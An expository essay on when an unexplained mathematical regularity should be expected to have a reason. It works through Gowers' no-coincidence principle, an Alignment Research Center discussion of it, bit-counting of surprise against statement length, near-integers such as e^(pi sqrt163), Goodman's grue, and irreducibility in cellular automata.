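# Brute facts and surprising facts: when a regularity should be expected to have an explanation

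## The argument and the exchange it comes from

In philosophy, a brute fact is a fact that has no explanation. Mathematics and computer science have a narrower version, a true statement with no explanation substantially shorter than checking it directly. Few people doubt that such facts exist. It is much less clear when we are justified in expecting that a regularity we cannot yet explain has an explanation. Mathematicians rely on some answer to this question whenever they believe a statement that nobody has proved.

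Two examples mark the ends of the range. Most people would accept that a particular cellular automaton just happens to run for exactly 100 steps and then die out. But if the digits of pi turned out to be unevenly distributed, with 3 making up, say, 11% of them instead of 10%, hardly any mathematician would accept that this just happens to be true.

### Automata, machines and normal numbers

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells, each in one of a few states, such as black or white, together with a rule that determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. All the cells change at once in each step. In the simplest well-known family, the cells form a row, and the rule depends only on a cell and the cells immediately to its left and right. There are eight possible patterns for those three cells, and a rule assigns black or white to each pattern, so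 the family has 2^8 = 256 rules. An automaton dies out when no black cells remain. Checking that one dies out after 100 steps requires no insight, because you can run it for 100 steps and see whether any black cells remain.

A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is an idealised computer. A head moves along an endless tape one square at a time, reading and writing symbols according to a finite table of instructions, and stops if it reaches an instruction to halt. Some Turing machine can compute anything that an ordinary computer program can. The halting problem is the task of determining, for an arbitrary machine and input, whether the machine ever halts, and it follows from Turing's work that no algorithm gets this right in every case. The difficulty is that the problem sets no limit on the number of steps. Running a machine for 100 steps shows whether it halts within that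 limit, but a machine still running after a billion steps may halt at the next step or run forever.

Timothy Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, gives the usual definition of a normal number in base ten. A number is normal if every finite block of digits appears in it, in the limit, as often as it would if the digits were random. Each single digit must approach a frequency of 1/10, each pair 1/100, each block of three, such as 137, 1/1,000, and so on. Because normality is a property of the limit, no finite stretch of digits can establish or refute it. Mathematicians widely believe that pi is normal, but they are very far from a proof. Gowers points out that nobody has even ruled out that every digit of pi is a 0 or a 1 from some point onwards.

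### Probability for a statement that is already true or false

Whether pi is normal is not a matter of chance, and neither is when an automaton dies out. Claims about them are already true or false, so it may seem odd to call any of these claims unlikely.

A probability can describe what a person knows about something already settled. Once a coin has been tossed and covered, it shows either heads or tails, but an onlooker can still correctly give heads a probability of one half. A mathematical fact differs from the covered coin in that the person could in principle work it out by reasoning alone. The trillionth decimal digit of pi follows from the definition of pi, but someone who has not computed it, and who knows of no structure that bears on it, can do no better than give a probability of one in ten to its being a 7. Such a probability is a default estimate. It usually treats the parts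 of a problem as random and independent because no connection between them is known. The lower the default estimate for a true statement, the more surprising its truth is. Digits drawn at random form a normal number with probability one, so the default estimate that pi is not normal is zero, and it would be infinitely surprising if pi were not normal.

Mathematicians often make judgments of this kind, though they seldom attach numbers to them. Gowers reports that they are extremely confident of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number greater than 4 is the sum of two odd primes) and quietly confident of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with consequences for how the primes are distributed. They think it probable that no fast method exists for factorising large integers, but would not be too surprised if one did. He suggests that, if pressed, they might even turn these attitudes into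 betting odds. Such judgments also help mathematicians decide what to try to prove. A mathematician who wants to show that P implies Q often looks for an intermediate statement R, such that P implies R and R implies Q. There may be several candidates, and trying to prove the wrong one can waste a lot of time.

Gowers thinks the judgments are mainly about whether there is likely to be a reason for a statement to be true, and only indirectly about whether it is true.

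### The no-coincidence principle

That answer needs a link between reasons and truth, and Gowers gives one in two closely related forms. His no-coincidence principle is that if an "apparently outrageous coincidence" happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. His "no-miracle" principle is that a surprising mathematical statement is true only if there is a reason for it to be true.

His argument about pi applies the principle. If pi were not normal, there would have to be some reason for the bias, and nearly all the reasons he can imagine would produce a bias clearly visible in the first million digits. No such bias appears, so there is probably no such reason, and pi is probably normal. He does not offer this as a proof, and he concedes that he has not rigorously excluded the possibility that pi "just happens" to contain only finitely many 7s. But he judges from mathematical experience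 that something so remarkable would have an explanation.

A reason, in this usage, need not be a proof. Eric Neyman set out the idea in *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a February 2025 post for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that works on AI safety. He wrote that if 3s made up 11% of all the digits of pi, there ought to be something a person could tell him that would make sense of the excess, whether or not it amounted to a proof. ARC has a practical interest in the idea because it hopes to explain how trained neural networks come to perform so much better than random ones. The post also contains a formal version of the principle for a certain kind of circuit.

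One reader of the post asked whether this was just the old problem of induction: nobody can show that the laws of physics will not change on some date in 2143, and people just assume that they won't. Jacob Hilton, also of ARC, replied that the two are related but distinct, and gave another variant of the pi example, in which 11% of the first million digits are 3s. (Random digits would include 100,000 3s on average, with a standard deviation of 300, so 110,000 is about 33 standard deviations above the mean, and the default estimate of its probability is below one in 10^230.) Inductive reasoning would lead one to expect a similar excess in the next million digits, whereas the no-coincidence principle leads one to expect a reason for the excess, which may or may not imply that it continues.

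If the excess of 3s went on for ever for no reason, then, induction would have succeeded but the principle would be false. Induction can also fail where the principle holds, as an example from Gowers shows. The number e^(π√163) begins 262537412640768743.999999999999, so it looks like a whole number. Extrapolating the run of nines would be a mistake, because the next digits are 2 and 5. But the run has a reason. The number has a natural expansion as a series whose first two terms are the whole numbers 640320^3 and 744, and whose remaining terms are extremely small. This explains both why the nines appear and why they end.

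Hilton also thought that the principle and induction about mathematical objects could lend each other some support. If surprising patterns have reasons, and reasons often imply that a pattern persists, then the principle gives some backing to induction. In the other direction, mathematicians have usually found reasons for apparently outrageous coincidences, and one may infer by induction that there is always a reason.

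### The dispute over things that are simply true

The sharpest disagreement under the post began with a commenter who thought the general principle almost certainly false. Some patterns hold for a very long time before they break. Skewes's number, for example, is an enormous upper bound on the first point at which the count of primes overtakes a standard estimate, which exceeds the count everywhere anyone has checked. Some true statements also have only astronomically long proofs in a given formal system, even though, as Kurt Gödel's speed-up theorem implies, they have short proofs in a stronger one. The commenter argued that it would itself be an enormous coincidence if such long-lasting patterns and such long proofs never occurred together.

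Hilton answered that a reason could be a heuristic argument, which estimates a quantity by assuming independence wherever no dependence is known, and which later arguments can revise. The length of the shortest proof would then not settle whether there is a reason. The sceptic doubted that this helped, and cited Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. *Can AI Solve Science?* starts from the observation that predicting a system is itself a computation. If the predictor's computations are no more sophisticated than the system's own, the predictor cannot count on finding a shortcut, and must do an irreducible amount of work to find out what the system does. The sceptic concluded that some things are true simply because they are true, with no general reason to expect a simpler explanation.

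The sceptic thought that anyone who rejects this must hold one of two positions. Either Wolfram is wrong and there are deep reasons why simple systems do precisely what they do, or irreducibility affects simple systems but somehow not the infinite objects that mathematicians like to study. The sceptic had limited sympathy with the second position, and agreed that something very fishy would have to be going on for pi not to be normal. But the sceptic thought the Collatz problem was already close to the arbitrary behaviour of Turing machines. It starts from any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats. The conjecture is that the sequence always reaches 1. The sceptic expected that some fraction of all the Collatz-like systems one could build from Turing machines would violate the principle.

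A second commenter suggested that one can accept brute facts and keep most of the principle. The suggestion amounts to three claims:

1. Unsurprising facts need no explanation.
2. Very surprising facts without a compact explanation are exponentially rare.
3. Infinitely surprising facts have a finite explanation.

In claim 1, the commenter concedes the sceptic's automaton example, writing that it is no surprise that some automata live for 100 steps, nor that any particular one does. Claim 2 is about frequency, so it allows exceptions. The commenter did not specify how the rarity grows, but the natural reading is that the share of facts without a compact explanation (one much shorter than a direct check) falls by a constant factor each time the default estimate halves. An excess of 3s in the first million digits of pi comes under claim 2 because it is a finite event with a tiny default estimate.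 An excess of 3s in the whole expansion comes under claim 3, which allows no exceptions but requires only that the explanation be finite in length.

The sceptic accepted the conclusion for pi but not the general rule. The sceptic argued that most sequences that are simple to describe and suddenly stop will have no pretty explanation, and that arbitrary things, such as automata that stop after exactly 100 steps, vastly outnumber "nice" ones such as pi. The sceptic would have welcomed a test to tell the two apart, but thought the halting problem made one impossible, and so fell back on mathematical taste. If something seems nice to mathematicians who have studied it for a long time, there is a good chance that it is.

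Wolfram takes a similar view in *A New Kind of Science*, arguing that mathematicians have tended to define their subject in a way that avoids irreducible behaviour. He predicts that today's mathematics will come to look like a small and uncharacteristic sample of what is possible. If he is right, the record of coincidences that turned out to have reasons comes from a biased sample.

Gowers also restricts his principle to sufficiently natural statements, but he tries to say what makes a statement natural. One of his examples uses the Ramsey number R(k,k), which is the smallest n such that, however one colours the links between n points red or blue, some k of the points are linked to each other in a single colour. If R(k,k) were about C^k for some very large k, with C a constant, mathematicians would expect the same for all larger k. Gowers also contrived the formula (2 + cos(π log₂ k)/10)^k,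 whose base alternates between 1.9 and 2.1 at successive powers of 2. If R(k,k) matched this formula at some very large k, nobody would be persuaded that it would keep doing so. He proposes that a statement is more natural the less it depends on particular constants, as opposed to parameters that vary with the context.

Hilton's reply to the sceptic relied on neither taste nor naturalness. He wrote that ARC hopes to use the complexity of the statement instead, that is, the number of bits it takes to pick the statement out from all those one could have made. There are many long statements, so some of them will describe unlikely events that happened by luck. Under the principle, one should therefore expect an explanation only when a coincidence is far too improbable for the number of available statements to account for it.

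The sceptic expected this to fail for the same reason that formal proof does. Any system of heuristic arguments will have limited power and its own Gödel statement, a truth it cannot reach and that will look like a coincidence from inside the system. On this view such cases are common, because most true statements in mathematics have no shorter explanation than that somebody checked them. The sceptic suspected that pi was a misleading example and offered a different model of a coincidence, in which someone picks an arbitrary automaton that takes 15,000 bits to describe, runs it for 15,000 steps, sees that it has not stopped, and concludes that it never will. The sceptic added that anyone who really believes human mathematicians cannot do what no formal system can do should answer "I don't know" when asked whether pi is normal. Another participant disagreed about taste, arguing that what mathematicians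 find beautiful or interesting reflects a deeper structure, which somebody may eventually manage to formalise.

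## Measuring surprise against the length of the statement

Hilton proposes counting instead of relying on taste. Before deciding that a true statement is too unlikely to be luck, one works out how many statements of the same length somebody could have made.

### How many coincidences to expect

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible messages, so n bits can pick out one statement from a class of 2^n. If every statement in the class has the same default estimate p, and chance alone decides which are true, the expected number of true statements is p·2^n. This holds even if the statements are not independent, because expected counts add.

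In a comment under the Alignment Research Center post, Hilton considered possibilities that each take 10 bits to specify and should each occur 1% of the time. There are 2^10 = 1,024 of them, so about 10 should occur by chance. Finding those 10 would not be surprising, and Hilton does not take the no-coincidence principle to imply that they all have reasons.

A statement with s bits of surprise has a default estimate of 2^−s, so the expected count p·2^n becomes 2^(n−s). In Hilton's example s is about 6.6, and 2^(10−6.6) is again about 10. When the surprise equals the length, we expect one statement to be true by chance. When the surprise exceeds the length, the expected count is below one and halves with every further bit. The probability that at least one statement in the class is true by chance is never greater than the expected count, so it is below 1 in 1,000 when the surprise exceeds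 the length by 10 bits, and below 1 in a billion when it exceeds it by 30. We should therefore expect a reason when the surprise is well above the length of the statement.

Hilton also applied the rule to whole groups of coincidences. If chance would produce about 10 of the 1,024 possibilities and 200 occurred, there ought to be a reason for the excess, even though none of the 200 is very surprising by itself. That reason might not distinguish the 190 or so extra cases from those due to chance.

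Gowers gives an example that is easy to check against the rule. He took the five digits of 2^1200 that begin at the 201st digit and added them to 1,000,000. About 7% of the numbers between 1,000,000 and 1,100,000 are prime, so before looking he gave the result a 7% chance of being prime. The result, 1,006,441, is prime. A 7% chance corresponds to just under 4 bits of surprise. But Gowers notes that he could as easily have started at the 130th digit or used digits of √2. Four bits are enough to pick one recipe out of 16, and someone who tried all 16 would expect about one prime.

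The 7% estimate also depended on what Gowers knew when he made it. If he had used the last five digits of 2^1200, the result would have been even, and he could have ruled out a prime. Anyone who sees that 1,006,441 ends in 1 and that its digits add up to 16 knows that it is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the estimate to about 27% and lowers the surprise to below 2 bits.

A run of six 9s within the first 800 decimal places of pi is a harder case. The default probability of six particular digits appearing at a particular place is one in a million, or about 20 bits of surprise. Specifying where the run begins takes almost 10 bits, and specifying which digit repeats takes just over 3, which leaves about 7 bits. People would also have noticed 123456, or a run of six 9s in some other famous number, and allowing for each such possibility reduces the remaining surprise a little. Gowers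 calls the run surprising but not surprising enough to demand an explanation, which is consistent with the few bits that remain.

The rule also applies to the sceptic's automaton, which takes 15,000 bits to describe and is still running after 15,000 steps. Among 2^15,000 automata, chance alone can produce a result with up to about 15,000 bits of surprise. Hilton therefore has no more grounds than the sceptic for expecting an explanation, unless the default estimate of the probability of such a long run is below 2^−15,000.

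### What counting proves about compression

The commenter who wrote that surprising facts without a compact explanation are "exponentially rare" may have had in mind a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. In any fixed programming language whose programs are strings of bits, fewer than one n-bit string in 2^k has a program more than k bits shorter than the string.

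We can prove this by counting programs. A program more than k bits shorter than an n-bit string has at most n−k−1 bits. There is at most one program of length 0, two of length 1, four of length 2, and so on up to 2^(n−k−1) of length n−k−1, which makes at most 2^(n−k) − 1 in total. Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than 2^(n−k) strings have a program that short. Since there are 2^n strings of n bits, the fraction that do is less than 2^−k. With k = 20, fewer than one string in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself, however long the strings are.

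Conversely, a string can be compressed if it passes a simple test that few strings pass. One such test is having at least 600 ones among 1,000 bits. Random bits pass it with a probability of about 1.4 in 10 billion, so passing carries about 33 bits of surprise. About 2^967 strings pass, so if they are listed in alphabetical order, a 967-bit number is enough to give any one string's place in the list. That number and a short program for the test are enough to reconstruct the string. In general, if passing a test carries s bits of surprise and the program for the test takes t bits, every n-bit string that passes has a description of about n − s + t bits, plus a small overhead for combining the parts.

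A string's randomness deficiency is its length minus its Kolmogorov complexity. A string that passes a simple and improbable test therefore has a deficiency of at least about s − t, where s is again the surprise and t is the length of the statement, in this case the test. By the counting theorem, fewer than one string in 2^k has a deficiency of more than k bits. So for strings chosen at random, being very surprising in a way that is simple to state amounts to being compressible, which is exponentially rare.

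This does not establish claim 2. The theorem is about the share of all n-bit strings, and mathematicians do not pick their objects at random from all strings. The first million digits of pi would take more than 3 million bits to write out, but a program of a few lines computes them, so they already have an enormous randomness deficiency. If 11% of them had been 3s, the same program would still have described the digits completely without helping us understand the excess.

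The description in the converse is not a reason either. It first states that the string has at least 600 ones, then gives its place among the strings that do. The 33-bit saving comes entirely from the surprising fact itself, so it would exist even if the string came from 1,000 fair coin tosses and the extra heads were due to chance.

### From rare surprises to likely reasons

Claim 2 could mean that surprising facts are rare, or that a surprising fact, when one does turn up, usually has a reason. The first reading is nearly true by definition. If default estimates are any good, only about one in a million of the statements with 20 bits of surprise that one might write down will turn out to be true by chance. The sceptic and the commenter disagreed about the second reading. To settle that, one needs to know how often statements of the relevant kind are true for a reason, as well as the default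 estimate.

Suppose a share q of the statements are true for a reason, and each of the rest is true by luck with probability 2^−s, where s is the surprise in bits. Among the true statements, the ratio of those with a reason to those without is then q to (1 − q)·2^−s, or about q·2^s if q is small. With q = 1/10,000 and 10 bits of surprise, the ratio is about 0.1, so luck is roughly ten times as likely as a reason. With 40 bits, the ratio is about 100 million to one in favour of a reason. The two are equally likely at about 13 bits, and each further bit doubles the odds of a reason.

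Among true statements with s bits of surprise, the share without a reason is about 2^−s/q once q·2^s is large. This share halves with each additional bit, which is the exponential decline that claim 2 needs. But this assumes that q stays roughly the same as s grows. If statements with 40 bits of surprise were true for a reason a billion times less often than statements with 10 bits, the odds that a true statement has a reason would be about the same for both. A defender of claim 2 therefore has to maintain that, as s grows, statements true for a reason become rare more slowly than statements true by luck. This is a claim about mathematics that no counting argument will prove.

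The length of the statement does not appear in the odds, q·2^s. Examining twice as many statements doubles both the lucky hits and the reasoned ones, so their ratio stays the same. Length matters when q is unknown and has to be guessed. If we expect only one statement in a class of 2^n to be true for a reason, then q is 2^−n and the odds are 2^(s−n), which depend only on how far the surprise exceeds the length. Hilton's rule can therefore be seen as a cautious guess at q, for someone who is willing to believe that some statements are true for a reason but has no idea how common they are.

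Mathematicians often do have some idea. A person who sees (√2 + 1)^30 as only a strange combination of roots and powers would think it very unlikely to be close to a whole number. In fact it is within about 3 × 10^−12 of a whole number, which is 37 bits of surprise. But Gowers points out that √2 + 1 is a root of a fairly simple quadratic equation, and that there might well be a reason for powers of such numbers to be close to whole numbers. Here, adding (1 − √2)^30 cancels all the terms with √2 in them and leaves a whole number, and (1 − √2)^30 is tiny. Somebody who knows this trick will use a much larger q for powers of quadratic roots than for arbitrary formulas.

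### Two near-integers

The number e^(π√163) differs from the nearest whole number by 7.5 × 10^−13. If its fractional part were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the chance of it being at least that close to a whole number would be 1.5 × 10^−12, twice the distance because it could fall on either side. That probability corresponds to about 39 bits of surprise.

Measuring the length takes more judgment. One reasonable class contains the formulas that combine a whole number up to 1,000 with two constants, each of which is e or π. There are two ways to bracket three quantities, three positions for the whole number, four choices for the pair of constants, and 25 choices for two operations out of addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and raising to a power. Because the formula also contains a square root, the class includes one extra function (square root, square, logarithm or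 change of sign) at any of five places. This gives 12 million formulas, so specifying one takes between 23 and 24 bits. The surprise exceeds the length by about 16 bits, and the expected number of formulas in the class that come this close by chance is about 1 in 56,000. With q = 1/10,000, the odds in favour of a reason are nearly 70 million to one.

The reason comes from the j-function, a central object in number theory. MathWorld's *Ramanujan Constant* credits Charles Hermite with observing the near-integer in 1859, long before Srinivasa Ramanujan, whose name it bears. The j-function has an expansion of the form 1/q + 744 + 196,884q + 21,493,760q² + …, in which every coefficient is a whole number (and q is now a variable, unrelated to the share above). For most values of q the total is nothing special. But 163 is the largest number for which a certain number system, built from the fractions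 and √−163, has unique factorisation into primes. As a consequence, the j-function takes the whole-number value −640320^3 when q is −1/e^(π√163). If you write x for e^(π√163) and rearrange, you get

x = 640320^3 + 744 − 196,884/x + 21,493,760/x² − …

Since x is about 2.6 × 10^17, the term 196,884/x is about 7.5 × 10^−13, which is the observed gap.

MathWorld's *Almost Integer* provides a check on this explanation. It lists 13 whole numbers n up to 1,000 for which e^(π√n) is within 0.001 of a whole number, where chance would give about 2. Five of them are within 0.00001, where chance would give 0.02. One of the five is n = 652, which is four times 163, so e^(π√652) is the square of e^(π√163). Squaring a near-integer multiplies its gap from the nearest whole number by about twice the number itself, so the result is not normally a near-integer. Here, though, the gap grows to almost exactly 393,768,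 which is twice 196,884. The next term of the expansion leaves a remainder of about 1.6 × 10^−10, which matches the value in the list. The explanation therefore accounts for this coincidence as well as the one that prompted it.

The other near-integer is e^π − π = 19.9990999…, which is within 0.0009 of 20, so the surprise is only about 9 bits. Finding a match this close takes little searching. With three quantities, each either e or π, two operations from the same five, and two ways to bracket them, there are 400 formulas. If their fractional parts were random, about 0.7 of these formulas would be expected to fall this close to a whole number. With a third constant to choose from, there are 1,350 formulas and between two and three expected matches. These figures are a little too high because some formulas are duplicates, but on any sensible count the surprise does not exceed the length of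 the statement by enough to matter.

Even so, part of the coincidence has a reason. MathWorld derives it from an identity for theta functions, which are sums of terms such as e^(−πk²t) over all integers k. A symmetry relates the sum's value at t to its value at 1/t (the online notes *Today I Learned* also start from this symmetry). Differentiating both sides at t = 1 gives the identity that MathWorld uses, which states that the sum of (8πk² − 2)e^(−πk²) over k = 1, 2, 3, … is exactly 1. The terms shrink so fast that the first one, (8π − 2)e^(−π), accounts for 0.99966 of the total. So e^π is close to 8π − 2, and e^π − π is close to 7π − 2, which is close to 20 because π is close to 22/7.

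Each of the two approximations is much less accurate than the final result. The theta identity leaves e^π larger than 8π − 2 by 0.00795, while 7π is smaller than 22 by 0.00885. These errors have opposite signs and nearly equal sizes, so they cancel to within 0.0009. MathWorld remarks that the choice of 22/7, which has no mathematical significance here beyond making the formula simple, makes the result about ten times more precise than it would otherwise be. So 3 of the 9 or so bits are luck, which shows that a fact can have a reason that explains only part of it.

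Some accounts date the explanation to September 2023, when A. Doman publicised it. According to MathWorld, several mathematicians had noticed the coincidence around 1988, and Noam Elkies used the same steps in lecture notes by 1998 and discussed them publicly by 2013. For at least part of the ten years before those notes, the coincidence may have looked like pure chance, and no one could have told otherwise from the 9 bits. Hilton's rule identifies cases where one should expect a reason, but it doesn't show that the other cases lack one. *Why is π² so close to 10?*, by Elkies, gives a short reason for a coincidence of only 2 bits. It starts from Leonhard Euler's theorem that π² is six times the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, and compares that sum with a slightly larger one that equals exactly 5/3.

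A formula discussed by Calkin and Gallagher (2024) is at the other extreme. If you add up e^(−n²/10^10) over all integers n, divide by 100,000, and square the result, you get a number that matches π for more than 42 billion digits but does not equal it. Some agreement is expected, because the sum divided by 100,000 approximates an integral whose value is √π. But 42 billion digits amount to about 140 billion bits, and the formula fits on one line. Calkin had seen the claim in print without an explanation, and worked out which techniques might explain it. The sum is again a theta function, and the same kind of symmetry applies.

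### Searches that nobody recorded

Anyone shown a striking formula needs to know how many others its discoverer tried, but this is seldom recorded. MathWorld attributes to K. Hammond the near-integers 88 ln 89 = 395.00000053, 510 log₁₀ 7 = 431.00000040 and 272 log_π 97 = 1087.0000002. All three multiply a whole number by the logarithm of another whole number, in base e, 10 or π. If both numbers can go up to 1,000, there are 3 million such formulas, and about three of them should come as close to a whole number by chance as 88 ln 89 does.

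MathWorld also lists 163/ln 163, which is 31.9999987, and gives its origin as unknown. A reader who has just learned what is special about 163 may suspect a connection. The surprise of a value this close to a whole number is between 18 and 19 bits. If the class consists of formulas that combine a whole number up to 1,000 with a function of the same number, using the five operations and four functions above, it has 20,000 members, or about 14 bits. That leaves only about 4 bits, before allowing for other types of formula that somebody might have tried.

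Press (2009), in *Seemingly Remarkable Mathematical Coincidences Are Easy to Generate*, gives several formulas that he calls fakes. One of them is π = (12/log 889)² + e^(−4), with natural logarithms, which is accurate to about 2 × 10^−16. If the formula's value could have fallen anywhere in an interval of length 1 around π, this accuracy would amount to about 51 bits of surprise, far more than for Ramanujan's constant, e^(π√163). But the formula contains three whole numbers, a constant, three operations and three functions. By the method of counting used above, there are about 10^16 formulas of that shape, or 53 bits. We should therefore expect a few of them to be equally accurate by chance, or perhaps only one or none, since many have values nowhere near π. Once its length is taken into account, Press's formula is no more impressive than Ramanujan's constant.

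Length can thus stand in for a missing record of the search. If somebody examined N candidates in a definite order, each can be identified by its place in that order, which takes about log₂ N bits. A class that contains everything the searcher might have tried is at least as large as the actual search. However, people who already know the result may draw the class too narrowly. It has to include the other targets and kinds of resemblance that would have seemed equally striking, which people tend to forget.

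### The choice of language

All these lengths depend on how we write formulas down. The count of 12 million for e^(π√163) included only meaningful formulas of a certain shape. If we instead count keystrokes on a keyboard with ten digits, e, π and eight symbols for operations and functions, the formula takes eight keystrokes at 4.3 bits each, or about 35 bits. The surprise then exceeds the length by less than 5 bits instead of 16, and the bound on the probability of luck rises from 1 in 56,000 to 1 in 26. Counting keystrokes is wasteful, since most sequences of eight keys are gibberish, but it is not absurd, and someone who used it would have much less reason to expect an explanation.

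In the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, this dependence is limited. A string's complexity in one general-purpose programming language exceeds its complexity in another by at most the length of a program that translates between them, which is the same for all strings. That length hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but it could easily exceed the 39 bits at issue for e^(π√163). The dependence matters less where surprise grows much faster than length. For its conjecture about circuits, ARC picked a property so unlikely that, as Hilton explained, one would not expect any circuit to have it by chance.

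A worse problem arises if people can invent a language after seeing the result. They can then give any string a name one symbol long. The counting theorem still holds in the new language, because there are never enough short names for every string, but the inventor can give those names to whichever strings they want to make look special. The length of a description is meaningful only if the language was chosen before the result was seen, or if people already used it for other purposes.

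Gowers has a different reservation about Kolmogorov complexity. He asks why it would be surprising if the six digits of pi that begin at the 20th decimal place were 000000, when nobody is surprised that they are 626433. He thinks the difference has to do with how easy the sequences are to describe, and he expects many mathematicians to think of Kolmogorov complexity at this point. But a sequence generated by a short program need not have a pattern as simple as those that usually count as miracles in ordinary mathematics. A short program can generate digits that look entirely random, as the one for pi does. Mathematicians would be astonished to find such a program for digits that had come from somewhere unrelated, but the coincidences they meet are not usually of this kind.

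### Grue and the naturalness of a statement

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the problem of language most sharply in his "new riddle of induction". He defined an object as grue if it is green until some future time, say the start of 2050, and blue after that. Every green emerald examined so far equally supports the statements that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue, but nobody expects emeralds to turn blue in 2050.

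A comparison of lengths will favour whichever words are already in the language. In English, "grue" takes longer to define than "green" because its definition contains a date. But suppose people grew up with the word "grue", and with a companion word "bleen" for things that are blue until 2050 and green thereafter. They would define "green" as grue until 2050 and bleen thereafter, so "green" would be the word whose definition needs a date.

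Gowers constructs a version of the riddle for Goldbach's conjecture. His modified conjecture is that no power of 2^1,000,000,000 is a sum of two primes, but that every other even number greater than 2 is. Computers have verified the original conjecture up to 4 × 10^18, far below the modified conjecture's first exception, so all the evidence fits both. The modified conjecture takes only a few more symbols to write, and this small difference in length cannot account for how much more confident mathematicians are in the original.

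Gowers resolves the case by asking what it would take for each conjecture to be false. For Goldbach's conjecture to fail, some large even number would have to avoid being a sum of two primes, which would be a miracle given how randomly the primes seem to behave. The modified conjecture fails if the primes behave as expected. A random model predicts that 2^1,000,000,000 is a sum of two primes in so many ways that the number of ways has about 300 million digits, so the default estimate of the probability that there is no way at all is unimaginably small. Hilton's rule leads to the same conclusion, because the modified conjecture is a short statement that would be enormously surprising if true, and there is no sign of a reason for it to be true. The default estimate is what separates the two conjectures here, and their length and naturalness matter little.

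Many questions have no random model to supply a default estimate, so more depends on which hypotheses seem natural. If every pair of n points on a circle is joined by a straight line, and no three lines cross at the same point inside, the lines divide the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points. The shortest rule that fits is that the number doubles each time. Gowers invents a longer rule that also fits, in which you "trouble" a number by doubling it if it is at most 10 and trebling it otherwise. Both rules are wrong, since six points give 31 regions.

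Simple geometry rules out doubling. Every region has a corner at one of the n points or at a crossing of two lines, and four of the points determine each crossing. Gowers uses this to show that the number of regions is never more than n^4, a bound that repeated doubling eventually exceeds. To someone who knows this, the natural hypothesis is the only polynomial of degree at most four that fits the first five numbers, which gives 31 for the sixth. Gowers roughly estimates a 75% chance, before the sixth point, that the number of regions follows a nice formula, and a 1 in 6 chance that 31 would come up anyway if it does not. Once 31 does come up, the odds calculation from earlier multiplies the prior odds of 3 to 1 by 6, so the probability of a nice formula rises to 18/19.

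Gowers's general criterion, that a statement is more natural the less it depends on particular constants, can distinguish between statements of the same length. A group is a set whose elements can be multiplied and inverted, though the order of multiplication may matter. One statement about groups is that if x² is the identity for every element x, then the order never matters. A second statement replaces x² with x⁵. The 2 can be removed by rephrasing the condition as "every element is its own inverse", but no such rephrasing removes the 5. The first statement is true and the second is false. Gowers says that if he had not known the answer, he would have expected the second to be true only as a special case of something more general, such as a rule for all primes.

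The criterion has the same weakness as length, because people brought up on "grue" would find the constant 2050 in the definition of "green". It also yields no numbers, so it cannot be used to judge how much surprise is too much. Hilton's count can be, once there is a class to count. In practice the two methods overlap. Gowers grants that the exception in his modified conjecture, which is easy to write down, would be less natural with a number that was harder to specify. The count for e^(π√163) included square roots and logarithms but no invented operations such as "troubling", and that choice was a judgment about which formulas are natural.

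## Facts with no shorter explanation in cellular automata and small programs

The sceptic's best evidence for brute facts comes from systems whose rules fit on one line but whose behaviour nobody can work out without running them. These systems produce a great many exact facts, such as the step at which a pattern dies out. Whether such facts count against the no-coincidence principle depends on how surprising they are, as well as on how hard they are to derive without running the system.

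### An automaton with a shortcut and one without

Rule 30 is one of the 256 automata in the simplest family. If a cell and its right neighbour are both white, the cell takes the colour of its left neighbour. Otherwise it takes the opposite colour. With 1 for black and 0 for white, a single black cell develops like this:

```
     1
    111
   11001
  1101111
 110010001
11011110111
```

The left edge is regular. From the third row on, every row starts with 110, and the fourth cell alternates between 0 and 1. But the middle column, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, has no known pattern. To find its millionth entry by filling in every row, you would have to colour about a trillion cells.

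In Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black on the previous step. If 1 stands for black and 0 for white, a single black cell produces the rows 1, 101, 10001 and 1010101. Every second cell in a row is white. The others, numbered from the left starting with 0, follow Pascal's triangle, with black for odd numbers and white for even ones. After t steps, cell k is therefore black exactly when t has a 1 in every place where k has a 1, with both written in binary. After 5 steps (101 in binary), cells 0, 1, 4 and 5 are black, and cells 2 and 3 are white. Finding the colour of a cell after a million steps takes a comparison of only 20 binary digits. Wolfram gives similar shortcuts for automata with repetitive or nested patterns, in which 20 steps of a second automaton replace a million steps of the first.

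How complex an automaton's pattern looks is a poor guide to whether it has a shortcut. Wolfram also describes a system in which a row of cells holds the digits of a number, and each step multiplies the number by a fixed factor m. The pattern looks complex and in many ways random, but each cell after t steps is a digit of m^t. Repeated squaring finds m^t with at most two multiplications for each binary digit of t, so the row after a million steps can be computed with at most 40 multiplications.

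### Theorems about prediction and explanation

Wolfram expects computational irreducibility, the lack of any shortcut for predicting a system's behaviour, to be common. He bases this on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which asserts that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple can perform computations as sophisticated as any other system's. The principle is a conjecture, and so is his "strong belief" that the vast majority of automaton patterns have no simple formula. In 2019 he offered a prize for settling whether finding the nth cell in Rule 30's middle column takes at least about n operations, because nobody had proved even this modest bound.

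Some theorems point in the same direction, though they concern whole classes of programs. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that more running time allows computers to solve more problems. It follows that no method whose running time grows only as a power of n can predict what every n-bit program will have done after 2^n steps. If such a method existed, someone could write a program that applied it to the program's own code and then did the opposite of what it predicted. The method would be fast enough for the program to finish within 2^n steps, so the prediction would be wrong.

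This does not identify any particular run as irreducible, because a single finite outcome always has a trivial predictor, a program that prints the right answer. The theorem also covers only predictions, whereas an explanation can be hard to find but quick to check. If the outcome of every such run had a short explanation that a computer could check quickly, the problem classes EXP and NP would be equal. Almost all complexity theorists believe that the classes differ, but no one has proved it.

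The case for brute facts is stronger when programs have no time limit. If every program that runs forever had a checkable proof that it does, and we could calculate a maximum length for that proof from the program's size, we could solve the halting problem by checking every text up to that length. Turing showed that this is impossible, so for any limit calculated this way, some program runs forever but has no proof of this within the limit, either because every proof is longer or because none exists.

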